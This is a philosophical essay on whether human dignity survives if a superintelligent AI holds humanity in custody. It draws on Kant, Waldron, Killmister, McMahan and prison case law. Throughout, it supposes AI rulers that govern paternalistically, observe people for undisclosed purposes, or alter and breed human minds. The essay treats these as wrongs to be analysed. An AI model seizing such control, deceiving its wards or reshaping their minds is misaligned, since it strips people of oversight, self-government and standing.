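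If people in an AI's custody had dignity only because the AI had regard for them, an AI with no regard for them could never violate their dignity, because they would have none. A worse ruler would therefore give its subjects fewer grounds for complaint. This is probably the best reason for basing dignity on something the ruler cannot control. But it doesn't prove that dignity is an inner worth, because the AI might also be unable to remove a dignity that human beings conferred on one another.

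In the guardian case, the argument implies that people keep their full dignity, so the question is whether the AI disrespects it. Kant's principles support arguments on both sides. He thinks that treating people as ends includes furthering their ends as far as we can, and the guardian may do this better than any human government. But he also thinks we use people merely as means if we treat them in a way they could not possibly agree to, as when someone makes a lying promise. A guardian that invites people to share in a decision it has already made deceives them in much the same way. If it tells them that it will listen and then decide alone, it deceives nobody, and the objection must instead be that it treats adults as children.

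People in the reserve case have a more obvious grievance. The AI studies them for purposes it does not disclose, so they cannot consider whether to agree. If the research were dangerous, Kant would presumably object as he did to experiments on the condemned. Harmless observation is harder to judge, especially if people could not understand what it was for. Yet people in both cases can still keep promises and help one another on principle, so they still have everything to which Kant attributes dignity.

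### Why anyone should protect what nothing can damage

The Stoics of ancient Greece and Rome taught that fortune cannot affect what matters in a human being, whether slave or emperor. Martha Nussbaum objects that if fortune cannot affect dignity, it is unclear why slavery harms it. The same objection applies to anyone who condemns custody by a superintelligent AI as an injury to dignity while insisting that the AI cannot affect dignity.

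If nothing can damage dignity, protecting it seems irrational. Zylberman illustrates this worry with a thought experiment. Someone inherits a precious diamond and has a powerful demon enchant it, so that if a thief comes within three feet, the diamond vanishes and reappears safely in the owner's control. The owner knows for certain that nobody can steal it, yet irrationally spends a fortune on a fortress, cameras and guards.

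Defenders of inner worth can reply that slavery is wrong because it breaches the claim to certain treatment that people's worth gives them, not because it removes that worth. Similarly, a debtor who refuses to pay does not cancel the debt, and the creditor can complain because the debt still exists. Kant similarly writes that rational nature is an end we must never act against, rather than one we must bring about.

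The reply explains why it is wrong to enslave people even if their worth survives. But it also implies that slavery harms their freedom, bodies and families rather than their worth. Zylberman distinguishes disrespect that matters because it is wrong from disrespect that matters because it damages someone's dignity, and the reply accounts only for the first. Al-Rawi would still be mistaken about what he had lost. Gilabert's condition-dignity could account for the damage, because slavery prevents people from exercising their capacities. Killmister answers that Gilabert still cannot explain why this damage matters so much if it cannot affect the underlying worth.

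The reply also assumes that worth gives its bearer a claim on others, and Zylberman doubts that value alone does. Destroying Michelangelo's *David* would be dreadful, but it would not wrong the statue, because nobody owes a statue anything. In the reserve case, an AI could make the mistake of valuing human beings only as curators value the *David*. It might consider them irreplaceable, guard them and keep them in perfect condition without grasping that it could owe them an answer. Defenders of inner worth therefore need a kind of worth that includes such a claim, and Bader's idea of a status may serve them better than the idea of a value.

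Zylberman proposes an alternative, which he admits is only a sketch. He compares dignity to solubility. Salt in a cupboard is soluble, but its solubility shows only when it meets water. Dignity likewise exists before anyone recognises it, and recognition completes it. On this account, people in the reserve would keep their dignity, but the AI's silence would leave it partly unrealised. That is closer to what victims report than a mere breach of duty is. But they would still recognise one another, and it is unclear how much the AI's recognition would add.

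### What the worth consists in

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political philosopher Laura Valentini finds the notion of inherent dignity opaque and therefore thinks it "uninformative" to base rights on it. She adds that the notion draws debates about human rights into deep metaphysics and distracts us from the main political function of those rights, which is to constrain "the conduct of powerful actors". Coghlan also considers Kant's intrinsic value worryingly metaphysical.

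Valentini is right that we learn little from the idea of inner worth. We can know that people in custody have kept theirs without knowing whether courtesy is enough or the AI must let them govern themselves. Kant's condemnation of paternal government and John Paul II's right of participation bear on this question, but neither follows from the claim that people have absolute worth alone.

Her complaint about distraction matters less in custody than in ordinary politics. Human rights constrain governments partly because courts, voters and other states can act against a government that ignores them. Nobody can act against the AI in this way. If it ever treats people better, it will probably be because it has found a reason to, and their worth is one of the few reasons people could offer it. But if the AI asked what that worth consisted of, they would need a better answer than that it is inherent.

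If dignity rests on people's capacity to reason and act on principle, an AI could recognise that capacity but could also destroy it. Dignity could instead rest on God's love for people, which an AI cannot take away, but nobody can demonstrate that love to an AI that doubts it.

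## Whether altering human minds would destroy the basis of dignity

The argument from inner worth depends on the assumption that custody doesn't change what people are, which is false if their minds are altered. But people can change a great deal without losing their dignity. An alteration destroys dignity only if it removes the ground of dignity, meaning the fact that gives someone dignity. As with a blow to the head, whether it does so depends on whether the ground is a soul or a working capacity for rational agency, meaning the ability to reason about what to do and act accordingly. McMahan (1996), in *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*, mentions a belief he doesn't share, that people with severe cognitive impairments have souls like everyone else's but brains that cannot express them. Someone who believes this could say the same about people whose brains an AI had altered.

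The AI might take the capacity for rational agency from an adult, stop a healthy child from developing it, or breed a lineage in which nobody ever has it. Four proposed grounds of dignity other than the soul have different implications for these people.

| Ground of dignity | Adult who loses the capacity | Child who never develops it | Member of the bred lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present capacity | Loses dignity | Never acquires it | Never has it |
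| Rational nature | Keeps it | Has it | Has it only if something blocks the capacity, not if it is absent |
| Bare humanity | Keeps it | Has it | Has it if still human |
| Relationships of care | Keeps it while the relevant ties last | Has it if able to share in such ties | Depends on who can still care for whom |

### Present capacity

The philosopher James Griffin holds that the dignity behind human rights is the status of a normative agent, someone who can choose and pursue a worthwhile life. Walters (2026), in *Love and the Basis of Dignity*, explains that Griffin knowingly excludes infants, people with serious mental disabilities and patients in a permanent vegetative state. Griffin thinks the term "human rights" has no definite meaning, and that reserving it for protections of agency would improve it.

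On this view, the AI destroys the dignity of every adult it alters. Many people find something like this view natural. In *Radical Cognitive Limitation*, McMahan describes asking his students why it would be worse to kill one of them than a squirrel outside the window. They mentioned self-consciousness, planning, language and the ability to tell right from wrong. He doesn't remember any student answering that they were human, had immortal souls or were made in God's image.

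Walters objects that dignity would then come and go. A man would lack it as a baby, acquire it later, lose it after a cardiac arrest, regain it on leaving hospital and lose it again to dementia. Griffin could make such changes less frequent by counting capacities that are only temporarily out of use, as they are during sleep. But *Having a Rational Nature as the Basis for Being a Subject of Rights* (Lee 2017) describes a case that this would not cover. Suppose a brain disease puts someone in a coma from which they will certainly wake, but with none of their memories or mental skills, so that they must learn even to walk and talk again. Killing them before they wake would still be wrong, although their old abilities are gone for good. An adult would be in the same position if an AI had erased their mind but was going to let it develop again.

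### The argument from infancy and disability

Griffin's exclusions also suggest a more general argument, which uses our judgments about people alive today to test what we say about altered humans:

1. If human dignity requires a working capacity for rational agency, altered humans have no dignity.
2. Newborn infants, some people with severe cognitive disabilities and people with advanced dementia also lack this capacity.
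3. So if human dignity requires it, they have no dignity either.
4. But they do have dignity.
5. Therefore human dignity does not require a working capacity for rational agency, and altered humans may have dignity without one.

What others owe people who lack the capacity for rational agency does not depend on how they came to lack it. A man who suffered brain damage in an assault has the same standing as one who suffered it in a fall. It therefore does not matter here that the AI altered its victims deliberately, whereas nobody causes dementia on purpose. A more relevant difference is that infants will probably become rational agents and people with dementia used to be. But some people with severe lifelong disabilities never have been and never will be, and the bred lineage resembles them most closely.

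The philosopher Eva Kittay questions whether it makes sense to say that a human being has the cognitive capacities of an animal. McMahan replies that every human brain develops gradually, from no psychological capacity to more than a chimpanzee has. An injury or a genetic defect could stop that development at seven months' gestation, and the child would grow up with a mind less developed than a chimpanzee's. Even if Kittay were right about people alive today, an AI could create such human beings on purpose.

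McMahan would rather question the fourth step. He thinks our higher moral status derives from our higher psychological capacities, and he doubts that people believe in equal status as deeply as they suppose. The people he has in mind can never enjoy many of the goods of human life, yet he knows of no egalitarian who calls for large sacrifices from everyone else to improve their lives. This is fairly weak evidence. People might oppose such sacrifices because they expect them to do little good, and McMahan acknowledges that most people would regard killing someone with this disability as murder.

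A better reply keeps the link between dignity and capacities but does not require rational agency. *Inclusive Dignity* proposes a list of capacities, including sentience, empathy, creativity and simpler forms of practical reasoning, any one of which is enough for dignity. Contented altered humans can feel, so they would still have dignity, as would infants and nearly everyone with a cognitive disability. The AI could destroy their dignity only by removing every capacity on the list. Walters doubts that any such list can cover every human being, and asks why it should contain those capacities and not others.

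The list also includes many animals, which *Inclusive Dignity* welcomes. But if a rescuer in a wildfire can save either a human being or a dog, the paper gives priority to the human being, whose dignity involves a wider range of valuable capacities. By the same reasoning, an unaltered human being should have priority over an altered one. The paper resists ranking human beings by their capacities but admits that this may be inconsistent with its view about the dog. If the inconsistency cannot be resolved, alteration might leave people with less dignity than others have, though not without any.

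### Rational nature

Lee and George (2008), in *The Nature and Basis of Human Dignity*, try to avoid such rankings by basing dignity on the kind of being someone is. Human beings have a rational nature, meaning natural capacities for conceptual thought, deliberation and free choice, even when they cannot exercise them. No one can lose this fundamental dignity while they exist as a human being. Being human is enough for this dignity but not required, since rational extraterrestrials would have the same worth.

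Lee and George's main argument is about equality. Intelligence, self-awareness and the capacity to suffer vary in degree, so if worth depended on them rather than on a nature, which does not come in degrees, some people would be worth more than others. They also argue that we value persons themselves and not just their attributes. If people were merely vehicles for valuable attributes, killing one child would be acceptable whenever it allowed the parents to have two more.

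Lee explains unexercised capacities with the example of Jane, a student who says she can run a marathon, meaning that she could after eight or ten weeks of training. He uses the term "radical capacity" for a capacity that needs time or healing before someone can use it. An embryo has a radical capacity to reason, and growing up only develops it further. Lee thinks it is arbitrary to base a right to life on how developed that capacity is.

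Altered adults, and children whose development the AI had stopped, would therefore keep their dignity if the AI had only blocked a capacity that remained in their nature. Lee takes this view of infants with anencephaly, who are born without most of their brain. He thinks something has impeded their capacity, which surgeons might one day restore. An AI skilled enough to alter minds might also be able to restore them, but it would have to bring out a potential that people still had, not install a new one.

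Lee holds that an individual must itself have the property that grounds rights, so he rejects the argument that members of the bred lineage would have dignity because they belonged to a species whose typical members can reason. In his view, a being with no radical capacity for reasoning would not be human, whatever its genome. The AI therefore could not deprive a living human being of dignity, but it could replace human beings with descendants who lacked this kind of dignity.

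The difference between blocking a capacity and removing it is hard to apply here. Suppose the AI adds a gene that stops the brain from growing beyond a certain stage. One could say either that the gene impedes the resulting creatures' rational nature or that they never had one. The AI could also breed humans in tiny steps over a thousand generations. If a rational nature has no degrees, one generation would have full human dignity and the next would have none, though parents and children would be almost identical. Lee and George's view avoids drawing an arbitrary line among living humans, but it seems to require one between these generations.

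### Bare humanity

Walters avoids that line by denying that dignity requires a rational nature. On the view he calls naïve humanism, being human is enough. He admits that this can look like prejudice, so he tries to support it with an argument about love. He argues that whatever is lovable is valuable and that it is fitting to love any human being, with or without rational capacities, so all human beings are valuable.

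Walters means a love of humanity directed at particular people, not romance or personal friendship. It includes caring about someone's good, recognising their value and being personally affected by what happens to them. He holds that loving people this way also involves seeing them as owed respect and refusing to trade them off against one another.

The argument requires that love for a person be fitting, not that anyone feel it. If an AI altered everyone so that nobody could love anybody, it would still be fitting to love each of them, so they would keep their dignity. A child whose development the AI had stopped would keep theirs too.

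Walters presents his view as a competitor to the others and calls it underdeveloped, without claiming to have proved it. A sceptic will ask why it is fitting to love every human being in this special way. If the answer is that human beings have dignity, the argument is circular. People also love their dogs, so love alone doesn't show that human beings have a distinctive worth. Walters allows that other creatures might have dignity too, but he still needs to explain what it is about human beings that makes this love fitting.

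Whether the bred lineage has dignity depends on what "human" means. McMahan notes that biologists base species membership on descent, not a shared essence, which suggests the lineage would be human however little its members could understand. But enough genetic change might eventually produce a new species, and we could not determine from naïve humanism alone whether that species had dignity. Lee might deny that the lineage is human long before a biologist would.

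### Relationships of care

Kittay writes as the mother of Sesha, who has cerebral palsy and cannot speak or care for herself. The Philosophical Salon's *How do we define what is human and what is not?* describes an incident in the home where Sesha lived as an adult. Someone wheeled her, wearing only a towel, along a corridor where residents and male staff could see her. Kittay calls this a slight to Sesha's dignity even if Sesha didn't experience it as one. The incident resembles Killmister's hypothetical case of Nora.

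Lee and George could also explain the slight, as could Walters, so the incident does not establish what gives Sesha dignity. In explaining human equality, Kittay emphasises that everyone is some mother's child, and so has needed and received care. An altered adult would still be someone's daughter or father. People who cannot plan their lives may still be able to love, so members of the lineage might also nurse and comfort one another.

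Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum offer a narrower account. They argue that a baby has a higher moral status than a dog with similar mental abilities because the baby can take part in a person-rearing relationship, in which someone brings it up to become a person. This changes the significance of what the baby does. Babbling, for example, might count as a beginner's attempt at conversation. The AI in the altered-minds case rears children with the opposite aim, but a child who could take part in such a relationship would not lose that ability merely because the AI refused to provide one. However, no adult in the lineage could raise a child in this way, and it is unclear whether a child can take part in a relationship that nobody can offer.

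Basing dignity on care raises an old problem about orphans. If dignity depended on actual relationships, an abandoned baby would have no dignity, and an AI could destroy people's dignity by separating them. Basing it on the ability to form relationships avoids this, but the AI could remove that ability. Kittay bases dignity on being a mother's child, which is more secure because nothing can change the fact that someone had a mother. But the AI might grow later generations without mothers, and it would be odd if they lacked dignity for that reason.

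### The wrong of removal and the standing that remains

Whichever ground of dignity is correct, the AI gravely wrongs an adult when it removes her capacity to reason. She has dignity when the AI acts, so even Griffin can say that the AI violates her dignity by destroying it. The views differ on her standing afterwards. If the AI later experiments on her, Griffin must explain why this is wrong without appealing to her present dignity, perhaps by citing her pain or her earlier wishes. On the rational-nature and bare-humanity views, each experiment violates the dignity she still has.

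Lee objects to theories that base rights on desires because, if a woman's right to life depended on her wanting to live, someone could remove that right by brainwashing her out of the wish. The AI in the altered-minds case does something similar when it removes people's wish for a life of their own. It would be strange if this injury made further injuries permissible. Even if the alteration left nobody to wrong afterwards, we wouldn't think this excused the AI, just as we don't think it excuses a murderer.

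Hershenov (2016) proposes a test of what brain-damaged adults are owed. Suppose a scarce serum could either heal them or turn healthy kittens into persons. He thinks it should intuitively go to the adults, and that theories tracing dignity to autonomy cannot explain why. Most people would probably agree that the adults should get it. But the serum would give the adults back something they had lost, which it would not do for the kittens. The test therefore supports the adults' claim to restoration more clearly than it shows that they still have dignity.

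The child's case is harder for Griffin because she had no working capacity when the AI intervened. Lee, following the philosopher Don Marquis, argues that we can harm someone by depriving her of a valuable future, even if she is not yet conscious. The AI could therefore have harmed the child before she had the dignity that Griffin describes.

### Whether a bred lineage has lost anything

Members of the bred lineage never had the capacity, so they have not lost it in the ordinary sense, but they might still be unfortunate to lack it. McMahan distinguishes how much well-being an individual has from how well off it is by some appropriate standard. A dog has less well-being than most people but may be flourishing as a dog. Whether members of the lineage are unfortunate depends on the standard by which we judge them.

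One way to judge whether someone is unfortunate is to compare them with what is normal for their species. McMahan imagines genetically enhanced chimpanzees that breed until they outnumber ordinary ones. By this standard the ordinary chimpanzees would become unfortunate, although nothing in their own lives had changed. If human beings were instead bred for reduced abilities, the members of that lineage would be unfortunate while they were few but normal once they included nearly everyone. The AI could therefore end their misfortune by altering the rest of humanity in the same way. Defining normal as the average of everyone who has ever lived would only delay this result, and McMahan doubts that the number of other people could affect how well off someone is.

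It is hard to say that the AI made members of the lineage worse off by breeding them, unless their lives are worse than no life at all. Perhaps they are unfortunate because they could have been born with better minds, but McMahan points out that sufficiently different genes would have produced different individuals. If the AI had allowed ordinary human beings to be born instead, these creatures might never have existed.

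McMahan tentatively prefers to judge whether individuals are unfortunate by comparing them with the best life they once had the capacity or inborn potential to lead. He imagines the philosopher Bertrand Russell reduced by a stroke to the mental level of a contented dog, and an infant whose brain damage prevents any further development. Both are unfortunate, Russell more so because he has lost developed abilities, not only the potential for them. An infant whose prospects were equally limited from conception is not unfortunate in this way. Altered adults resemble Russell, and children whose development the AI stopped resemble the brain-damaged infant. Members of the lineage resemble the infant who never had the potential.

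McMahan concedes that this can seem arbitrary when we picture the two infants in adjacent cots. He replies that if doctors could either repair the damaged brain or enhance the other, repair would seem more important. Not everyone will share that intuition. Even if it is right, it applies to the lineage only if its members begin life without the potential to reason. If the AI blocks that potential in every new embryo, each embryo loses something, even in the hundredth generation.

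Breeding people without the potential may also wrong their ancestors, whose children the AI uses for a purpose they never accepted. And humanity may lose something that no individual loses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist George Kateb distinguishes the status of individual human beings from the stature of the human species, which he considers beyond comparison with that of other species. He doesn't think the species exists apart from its members. But if its stature depends on what its members can do, such breeding could destroy it without taking anything from anyone alive at the time.

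## Dignity as equal rank, and what happens to it in custody

Several philosophers think human dignity is more like a dukedom than like a soul or a rational nature. A person could have a soul or a rational nature even if nobody else had ever existed, but there can be no dukes without a society that recognises them. This view makes it easier to say what dignity consists of, since a rank comes with known rights and privileges. But governments have abolished ranks before, and a superintelligence might abolish this one.

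### A nobility that includes everyone

Lawyers long used "dignity" for titles and offices. English judges held that a bishop had more dignity than an abbot, and that a doctorate was a dignity but a chaplaincy was not. Waldron (2009), in *Dignity, Rank, and Rights*, argues that human rights law kept the notion of rank but gave everyone the same high rank. He takes this idea from the philosopher Gregory Vlastos, who compared a modern society of equals to a caste society with only one, very high caste.

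One of Waldron's examples is the arrest of Isabel, Countess of Rutland, in 1606. Officers stopped her coach in Cheapside and took her to a debtors' prison, where she stayed for about a week until she paid the thousand pounds her creditor claimed. The court of Star Chamber held that the arrest was illegal. Nobody could arrest a countess for debt, partly because of her dignity and partly because the law presumed that she had enough land to seize instead. A commoner had no such protection. Waldron observes that today we extend the countess's immunity to all debtors.

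Waldron finds the same pattern elsewhere. In 1606 a nobleman could sue over insults that a commoner had to put up with, and many countries now have laws that protect whole ethnic and racial groups from public abuse. Chivalry might once have protected a captured knight while his captors slaughtered the common soldiers, but the Geneva Conventions forbid "outrages upon personal dignity" against any prisoner. Some privileges change when everyone has them. A nobleman could insist that the king consult him about affairs of state, but the same entitlement can feel worthless to one voter among tens of millions. Waldron thinks we should still regard the vote as a peer's right to be consulted.

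Waldron distinguishes two kinds of legal status. Bankrupts, children and soldiers have a condition-status, which depends on a situation that anyone might be in. Slaves and serfs had a sortal-status, which classed them permanently as a certain sort of person. Waldron understands the principle of human dignity to be that there is only one sort of human person.

People in superintelligent custody would be wards from birth to death because they were human, not because of anything they had done or a stage of life they were passing through. Their position would therefore be more like serfdom than bankruptcy. Since everyone would be in it, all humans would still hold the same rank, but it would be much harder to maintain that this rank was a high one.

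### Governing people who can answer back

Waldron thinks the most pervasive protection for this rank comes from ordinary legal procedure. Officials mostly publish rules and leave people to apply the rules to themselves, which he contrasts with herding cows with a cattle prod. People often have to work out what a rule demands, as when drivers must judge what speed is reasonable in fog. If there is a dispute, both sides can give evidence and argue about what the law means, and the tribunal has to respond to their arguments when it gives its reasons. This makes deciding about a person different from deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house.

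The guardian might govern people gently without publishing its rules, trusting people to follow them or giving reasoned answers to their appeals. An AI that could predict what people were going to do would hardly need to tell them the rules. It could arrange roads, prices and conversations so that nobody ever wanted to speed. On Waldron's account, a guardian that steered people this way would respect their rank less than one that did those three things, even if the steering made them happier. Asking for people's opinions would not be enough, because a hearing also requires a reasoned answer.

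A fair hearing against a superintelligence would also be hard to arrange. Waldron follows the philosopher David Luban in holding that litigants need lawyers because dignity requires a court to hear people even if they are inarticulate or know no law. Everyone would be inarticulate compared with the guardian, so the nearest thing to a lawyer would be a second AI that argued for them. Somebody would have to make sure that this AI was on their side.

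Even perfect hearings would not give people a share in government. Waldron separates legal citizenship, which is equal standing in the legal process, from political citizenship, and the guardian could grant the first without the second. He cites the American judge Learned Hand, who imagined being ruled by "a bevy of Platonic guardians" and said he would miss having, at least in theory, some part in directing public affairs. Hand knew that his vote decided nothing, but he enjoyed the sense of taking part in a common venture. He replied "My brother, the Sheep" to the objection that a sheep in a flock might feel something similar.

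People in the reserve case get no hearings or reasons from their keeper, so they are in the position of the rabid animal. In the altered-minds case, people cannot apply rules to themselves at all. Waldron deals with infants by borrowing John Locke's idea that children are not born in a state of full equality but are born to it. They are like heirs to a title. This doesn't help the bred lineage, whose members will never inherit it.

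### A rank that people confer on one another

Waldron leaves open whether the legal rank reflects a deeper moral one. He mentions Hannah Arendt's account of ancient Athens, where free-born men treated one another as political equals because it made a certain kind of community possible, not because they believed they were equal by nature. Human dignity might be a human invention of the same sort.

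Killmister makes the stronger claim that it is one. She thinks human beings created human dignity by forming a worldwide community, much as the legal profession created the dignity of judges. This community has the same boundary as the species, but only because people have given that boundary a meaning. The respect we owe one another is a norm we constructed and could modify. In her later book, as Rozeboom explains, she reverses the usual relation between dignity and human rights, so that having human rights is part of having human dignity.

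This account covers people with severe cognitive disabilities more easily than theories based on rational agency do. Killmister suggests that a community can admit people as honorary members even if its standards of conduct cannot apply to them. The contented people in the altered-minds case could therefore keep their human dignity as long as someone counted them as members.

But a community can withdraw the dignity it has conferred. Killmister accepts that someone could in principle have no dignity because no community had conferred any. She also notes that some people have more power than others to shape the norms. In custody, the AI might have nearly all of that power. Awkwardly, her account implies that if worldwide practices created human dignity only in the last century or so, an eighteenth-century slave trader could not have violated anyone's human dignity.

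### Standing to make claims

A rank gives its holder the standing to demand things. In *The Nature and Value of Rights*, Feinberg (1970) illustrates why this matters with Nowheresville, an imaginary place whose inhabitants may be as benevolent and compassionate as we like but have no rights. They can hope for good treatment and be grateful for it, but they cannot claim it as their due. Feinberg suggests that human dignity may simply be "the recognizable capacity to assert claims."

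Life under the guardian somewhat resembles life in Feinberg's Nowheresville. People there get nearly everything a kind ruler could give them, but they would have no right to invoke if it stopped tomorrow. Class notes from Pomona College object that people without rights could still criticise one another, so Feinberg hasn't proved that rights matter as much as he thinks. The guardian's wards could certainly criticise it, but criticising someone is different from having a claim against them. Anyone may criticise a man for not repaying a loan, but only the lender can insist on repayment or let him off.

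Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, builds a general theory on this difference. The theory concerns reasons that depend on one person's authority to demand something of another. If a man is standing on your foot, your pain gives anyone a reason to get him off it. Telling him to move gives him a further reason, but only because you have the authority to tell him. Darwall applied the theory to his own interview with the magazine 3:16 AM, saying that the interviewer had no standing to send him such a long list of questions out of the blue but did have standing to invite him to take part. Darwall believes that in dealings like these we all presuppose a shared basic authority to make demands of one another and hold one another accountable.

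### The argument that the AI could abolish the rank

If dignity is a rank, someone could argue that custody puts it entirely in the AI's hands:

1. A rank exists only where it has recognition.
2. In custody, the AI controls the practices through which people recognise ranks.
3. Whoever controls those practices can end the recognition.
4. Therefore the AI can abolish human dignity.

A draft of Waldron's first lecture mentions a partial precedent. In the reign of Edward IV, Parliament stripped George Nevill, Duke of Bedford, of his title, though he had committed no crime. Its stated reason was that he was too poor to support the dignity, and that poor lords tended to turn to extortion. The jurist William Blackstone later called this a singular instance and maintained that a peer could lose his nobility only by death or by attainder, the penalty for treason and similar crimes. Still, the Act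 took effect, and an AI in Parliament's position could presumably strip everyone of their rank.

The first premise is true of dukes, but it doesn't specify how much recognition a rank needs. A rank can survive a good deal of abuse. Waldron mentions that American guards herded prisoners with cattle prods and that judges could silence defendants with electric shocks. He concludes that the American legal system had standards and fell short of them. Killmister argues similarly in her book that segregation violated the dignity of Black Americans as citizens, because the Fourteenth Amendment had made them citizens in law whatever white officials did.

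These replies rely on a legal order that still functions. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that a single rule can exist even if people often break it, but that a whole legal system exists only if people generally obey it and officials accept it. He mentioned the White Russian exile who kept claiming property under tsarist inheritance law. The exile might have been right about that law, but it was no longer in force anywhere. Someone who cited the Universal Declaration to the AI might be in the same position.

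In the guardian case, however, the AI might leave courts and parliaments running, provided they never affected anything important. Human beings would then still have equal rank under working institutions, and the argument would show only that the AI could take that rank away whenever it chose.

### Recognition among captives

In David Lean's film *The Bridge on the River Kwai*, which Waldron also discusses, Japanese forces hold a British colonel named Nicholson in a prison camp. Nicholson insists that the laws of war exempt officers from manual labour. The camp commander disagrees and punishes him for it. The Japanese can refuse to honour Nicholson's rank, but they cannot take it away, because the British army gave it to him and his men still treat him as their commander.

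If human beings conferred human dignity on one another, the AI is in the camp commander's position. It did not help confer that dignity, so its indifference does not revoke it. People in the reserve could still settle quarrels by hearing both sides, refuse to let the strong take food from the weak, and treat one another as equals in everything they controlled. Killmister's account does not require the AI to take part in these practices.

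But the AI would have more power over this recognition than the commander has over Nicholson's men. It could isolate people, reward informers or put some captives in charge of the rest, and over time their equality might disappear without any change to their brains. It could also remove people's ability to recognise anyone, as in the altered-minds case. If it altered everybody except one woman, the human dignity of the whole species would depend on her and would end when she died. This strange result counts against the idea that dignity depends wholly on recognition.

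Captives' recognition of one another also doesn't settle what their keeper owes them. Nicholson's rank gives him a claim against the commander only because the laws of war are supposed to bind both sides. A private club can give its president a title, but outsiders don't have to honor it. People in custody can likewise decide what they owe one another, but their agreement alone cannot give the AI a duty. They would need to show that the AI also had reason to accept their rank.

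In his criticism of Killmister, Rozeboom asks whether norms that protect all and only members of our species are justified, or are just a by-product of our wish to feel superior to other creatures. He thinks the species boundary is arbitrary from the standpoint of everyone to whom we address our demands, unless it marks something else that matters. An AI that understood the demand could raise the same objection. Rozeboom suggests that a practice centred on our species may be the best way to prevent abuses like those that led to the human rights treaties. This is a good answer to human rulers, who have a bad record of deciding which people count, but the AI might reply that it had no such record.

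### Claims that nobody answers

In *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, Feinberg defines a right as a claim whose recognition is "called for" by legal rules or, for a moral right, by moral principles. Recognition can be called for even when nobody gives it. If a captain sees shipwrecked sailors and sails past them, they still have a claim to rescue, and he wrongs them because they have it.

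On this definition, people have a claim against the AI even if it never acknowledges the claim. Whether the AI can remove that claim depends on what requires the recognition. If only human law requires it, the AI can repeal the law. If moral principles require it, the AI can't repeal them, but then people hold their rank whether or not anybody recognises it, and the first premise of the argument for loss is false.

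One of Waldron's own examples suggests that rank does not depend on recognition by powerful institutions. In 1907 the Oxford philosopher Hastings Rashdall wrote that the well-being, and perhaps the existence, of countless Chinese and Black people would have to be sacrificed so that a much smaller number of white men could live a higher life. The practices of the British Empire gave him little reason to think otherwise. If rank existed only where powerful institutions recognised it, Rashdall would have been right about who held the higher rank. Nearly everyone now thinks he was badly wrong, even in 1907. Anyone who agrees should also deny that the AI could make people inferior by running the world as though they were.

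It still matters whether the AI can respond to a claim. Korsgaard (2007) points out in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within* that if you make a demand and expect the other party to treat it as a reason, you commit yourself to thinking that you share some normative ground. If the AI in the reserve case understands moral reasons and ignores them, people's demands are legitimate and it wrongs them by not responding. If it cannot respond to such reasons at all, people have no claim on the AI itself, but they keep their standing to make claims on one another and on whoever built it.

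### What prisoners keep

Prisons are the closest thing to superintelligent custody that the law regularly deals with. Waldron thinks bans on degrading treatment matter most in places like prisons, where other people have almost complete control over how someone lives. He thinks a person must be able to undergo a lawful punishment while "remaining upright and self-possessed." Following the legal historian James Whitman, he suggests that some European countries now punish everyone as they once punished nobles, not as they punished slaves. The United States is a harder case, because the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery "except as a punishment for crime."

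Article 10 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires respect for prisoners' inherent dignity and makes reform and social rehabilitation the essential aim of prison systems. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, said in 1992 that prisoners keep all their covenant rights, subject only to restrictions that are unavoidable in a closed environment, and that a state cannot excuse bad treatment by citing a lack of money. By this standard, a keeper must justify each restriction separately and cannot argue that people lose their other rights because they are in custody.

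The United States Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in *Brown v. Plata* (2011). California was holding about 156,000 people in prisons designed for roughly 80,000. Prisoners died because they could not get medical care in time, and staff kept suicidal men for long periods in cages the size of telephone booths, without toilets. A lower court had ordered the state to reduce the prison population to 137.5 per cent of design capacity within two years. The Supreme Court upheld the order by five votes to four, finding that the lack of care was cruel and unusual punishment. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that "prisoners retain the essence of human dignity inherent in all persons." He reasoned that the state must provide for prisoners because imprisonment takes away their means of providing for themselves.

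The guardian would easily pass that test, and so might the keeper in the reserve case. But dignity in prison involves more than food and medicine. In 1976 a regional court in Verden was trying a man for a murder committed to conceal another crime. The judges doubted whether the mandatory life sentence was constitutional and referred the question to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. In 1977 that court upheld the sentence, but only on condition that every prisoner had a real chance of regaining freedom. Stripping someone of all hope of release, it held, strikes at the core of human dignity. The possibility of a pardon was not enough, so parliament had to specify by law when and how a court could release someone serving life. In 1981 parliament introduced a review after fifteen years.

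The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar conclusion in *Vinter and Others v. United Kingdom* (2013). Douglas Vinter had murdered a colleague, served his sentence, and murdered his wife after his release. He and two other murderers were serving whole-life orders, under which a minister could release them only on compassionate grounds, which in practice meant they had to be dying or seriously incapacitated. Ministers had reviewed such sentences after twenty-five years until a new law ended the reviews in 2003. By sixteen votes to one, the judges held that whole-life orders without such a review were inhuman or degrading treatment. They cited the German judgment and called respect for human dignity the very essence of the European Convention. They said a prisoner serving life must have some prospect of release and must know from the start what he has to do to earn it. The ruling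 freed none of the three men, and in 2017 the same court accepted that English law, as British judges had since clarified it, gave prisoners enough prospect of release.

### Custody without end

None of these courts concluded that a prisoner had lost his dignity, even a man who had murdered twice. They treated neglect and hopelessness as violations of dignity the prisoners still had. If that is right about prisoners, it should apply at least as strongly to people in superintelligent custody, who have done nothing to deserve confinement.

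Either keeper would struggle to meet the requirement of a prospect of release. The guardian might promise to hand back control if it judged this wise, but such a promise resembles a pardon, which the German court found insufficient because it depends on the ruler's discretion. To satisfy the judges in *Vinter*, the guardian would have to tell people what they needed to do to be released, review their case at set times, and release them if they had done it. In the reserve case, the AI tells people nothing, so they could not know whether they had any hope of release.

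The German court held, as an exception, that imprisoning someone for life need not violate his dignity if he remains dangerous. An AI that ruled people because they might build a rival could invoke this exception by arguing that humanity will always be dangerous. But the court had in mind an assessment of an individual prisoner. The AI would be confining infants for what other people might do, and no court could check its assessment.

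The comparison with prisons fails in other ways. A released prisoner returns to a society outside the walls, but people in the AI's custody have nowhere outside to go. They would be free only if the AI gave up its final control over them where they lived. A better model might be the United Nations trusteeship system, which after 1945 required states administering certain territories to promote those territories' progress towards self-government or independence. The daily life of the guardian's wards is also very different from a prisoner's, since they may travel, marry and work. Although a judge might therefore see less need for hope of release, the German court was concerned with a person's chance of regaining freedom, which comfort does not provide.

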